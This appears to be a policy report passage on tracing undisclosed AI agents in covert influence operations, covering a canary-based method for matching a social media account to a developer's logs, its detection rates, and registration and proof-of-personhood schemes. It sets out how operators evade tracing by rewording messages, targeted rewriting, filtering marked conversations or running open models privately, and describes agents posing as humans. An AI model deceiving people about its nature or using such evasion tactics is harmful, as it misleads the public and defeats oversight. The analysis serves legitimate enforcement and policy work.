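OpenAI says it exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Like platforms' takedown reports, this count leaves out whatever the company missed or chose not to publish. OpenAI had a commercial interest in publicising the Chinese campaign, because it depends on new data centres and some of the accounts targeted it. It publicised the campaign even though it had concluded that the posts reached hardly anyone.

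Developers cannot enforce their rules this way against someone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and runs it on private hardware. The developer then has no customer account to close and no record of the prompts. OpenAI says China's "cyber special operations" emphasise Chinese models run this way. An operator who rents an open model from a hosting company is easier to catch, because that company can keep logs and close accounts. If IntelEye ran its DeepSeek agents on its own machines, DeepSeek could not monitor or stop them.

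### Tracing an agent to its account

Suppose a regulator suspects that "Laura Bennett", an account on X, is an AI agent but doesn't know who runs it or which model it uses. The model's developer has the customer's details but can't tell which of its millions of conversations belongs to the account. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a method for matching the account to the conversation.

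1. An authorised investigator writes to the agent and includes a distinctive signal, which Chocron and colleagues call a canary.
2. The investigator notes when the agent read the message and asks each likely developer to search its logs for a short period around that time.
3. The developer looks for customers whose model received the canary.
4. It warns or bans the customer, or gives the investigator the account details if the law allows.

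The simplest canary is an unusual string of characters. The investigator might reply to "Laura Bennett" that her landlord's letter had the reference HX-4471-QP. If the agent passes the investigator's reply to its model, the string will appear in the developer's logs. In tests, a plain search recovered every reference code the researchers had put into a conversation.

A hostile operator can defeat this by having another program reword every message before the agent's model sees it. The researchers therefore also tested canaries based on meaning or style, such as a particular mood or conversational habit. None of these is unusual alone, so the investigator secretly picks several and the developer looks for the combination. With 30 properties, there are 142,506 ways to choose five. A conversation matches if a detector finds at least a set number of the five.

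| Test | Needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages read by an agent | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The conversation test is the closest to an agent arguing on a social network, and it gave the worst result against a well-informed operator. In targeted rewriting, the operator knows all 30 properties but not which five were chosen, and replaces each one it finds. This cut the share of conversations detected to less than a fifth.

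Using nine properties made the method much more robust. Targeted rewriting then reduced recovery only from 100% to 84.7%, and it damaged the messages the agent had to answer. They became twice as long on average and lost 28% of their names and 27% of their numbers. An agent missing that much information will make strange replies, which could expose it anyway.

The operator's other option is to have the agent ignore any conversation that contains too many of the 30 properties. Ordinary people's messages contain them too, so at one strict setting an agent would have had to ignore 84% of unmarked conversations. That would reduce "Laura Bennett's" replies from forty a day to about six.

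Even a low error rate can produce many false matches. If a developer's customers had 10,000 conversations under way during the search period, a 1.5% error rate would produce 150 false matches alongside the real one. The investigator could narrow them down by repeating the test with new properties. If the errors were independent, three rounds would leave an expected 0.03 false matches and would still find the agent 90% of the time. Each round takes several messages, because the researchers put each property in a separate one, but an agent that argues readily would probably keep replying.

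A match shows that a customer's model read the canary, but that model may not have written the reply. If the exchange is public, a reader who pasted it into the same chatbot for a summary could also produce a match. The developer would have to check whether the model's output was the text that "Laura Bennett" posted.

The method also identifies only an account, so an operator who signed up through a VPN with false details would lose access but might remain anonymous. It can't find agents whose models run on the operator's own hardware. The tests used synthetic conversations, so nobody yet knows how well the detector would work on a large developer's real traffic.

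Developers would need to keep logs and let outsiders request searches of them. An authoritarian government could use such searches to unmask a dissident who has a chatbot polish her posts. Chocron and colleagues want only authorised bodies to make requests, with a record of each one and a review before the developer acts, but these safeguards depend on who authorises those bodies.

### Registered agents and proof of personhood

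Tracing begins after someone becomes suspicious, but other schemes would establish what an account is beforehand. In a registration scheme, an agent carries a digital credential that links it to its owner, and a platform checks the credential before showing a label. The Commission has suggested a version of this in which agents use the EU's digital identity wallets.

Registration would make honest disclosure more reliable, because nobody could forge the label or attach someone else's name to it. A regulator would also know at once whom to contact. But the operator of a covert agent would not register, and an account without a credential could belong to an unregistered agent or to an ordinary person.

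Proof-of-personhood schemes take the opposite approach and certify people. World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, scans a person's irises and issues a credential showing that the holder is a unique human, without requiring a name. This is stronger than X's liveness check in one respect, because an operator who wanted 10,000 accounts would have to recruit or pay 10,000 people.

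For a single account, the credential has the same weakness as a liveness check, because its holder can let an agent use it. The account would then look more trustworthy, much as accounts with paid checkmarks did on X.

A platform could combine the two schemes by requiring every account to present one credential or the other. An undisclosed agent would then have to use a person's credential, and a platform that caught it could refuse that person another account. Everyone else would need a credential too, including people who don't want an iris scan just to post. Tracing is the only one of these methods designed for an operator who refuses to cooperate. It requires nothing of ordinary users, and Chocron and colleagues present the lack of universal registration as an advantage.

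### Comparing the enforcers

| Enforcer | Reach | Evidence | Speed so far | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's prosecutors | Operators with people or assets in reach of a US court | Subpoenas | No known case in seven years | Up to $2,500 per violation, and injunctions |
| National authorities under Article 50 | Providers and deployers, in practice those with a presence in the EU | Documents, complaints and tests | No known fine in four months | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
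| European Commission under the Digital Services Act | The largest platforms | Platforms' internal documents and data | Nearly two years to fine X | Up to 6% of turnover |
| US Justice Department and courts | Infrastructure and people in the US | Search warrants | Occasional cases | Seizure and prosecution |
| AI developers | Their own customers | Prompts, outputs and account details | Not published | Loss of access to the model |
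| Platforms | Accounts on their own service | Logins, devices and behaviour | Hours to years | Label, demotion or suspension |

The enforcers that can act fastest have the mildest sanctions. An operator can replace a suspended account or a closed ChatGPT subscription within a day. A fine of 6% of turnover would be serious for any platform, but regulators would impose it only after years of correspondence.

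Enforcers also need one another's evidence. If a French reader complained that "Laura Bennett" was an undisclosed agent, the national authority would first have to learn from X who ran the account or how it posted. It could then ask the AI developer whether a customer's model had written the replies. But developers don't have to keep every conversation indefinitely, so if the authority took as long as the Commission has in the TikTok case, the logs that could prove the breach might no longer exist.
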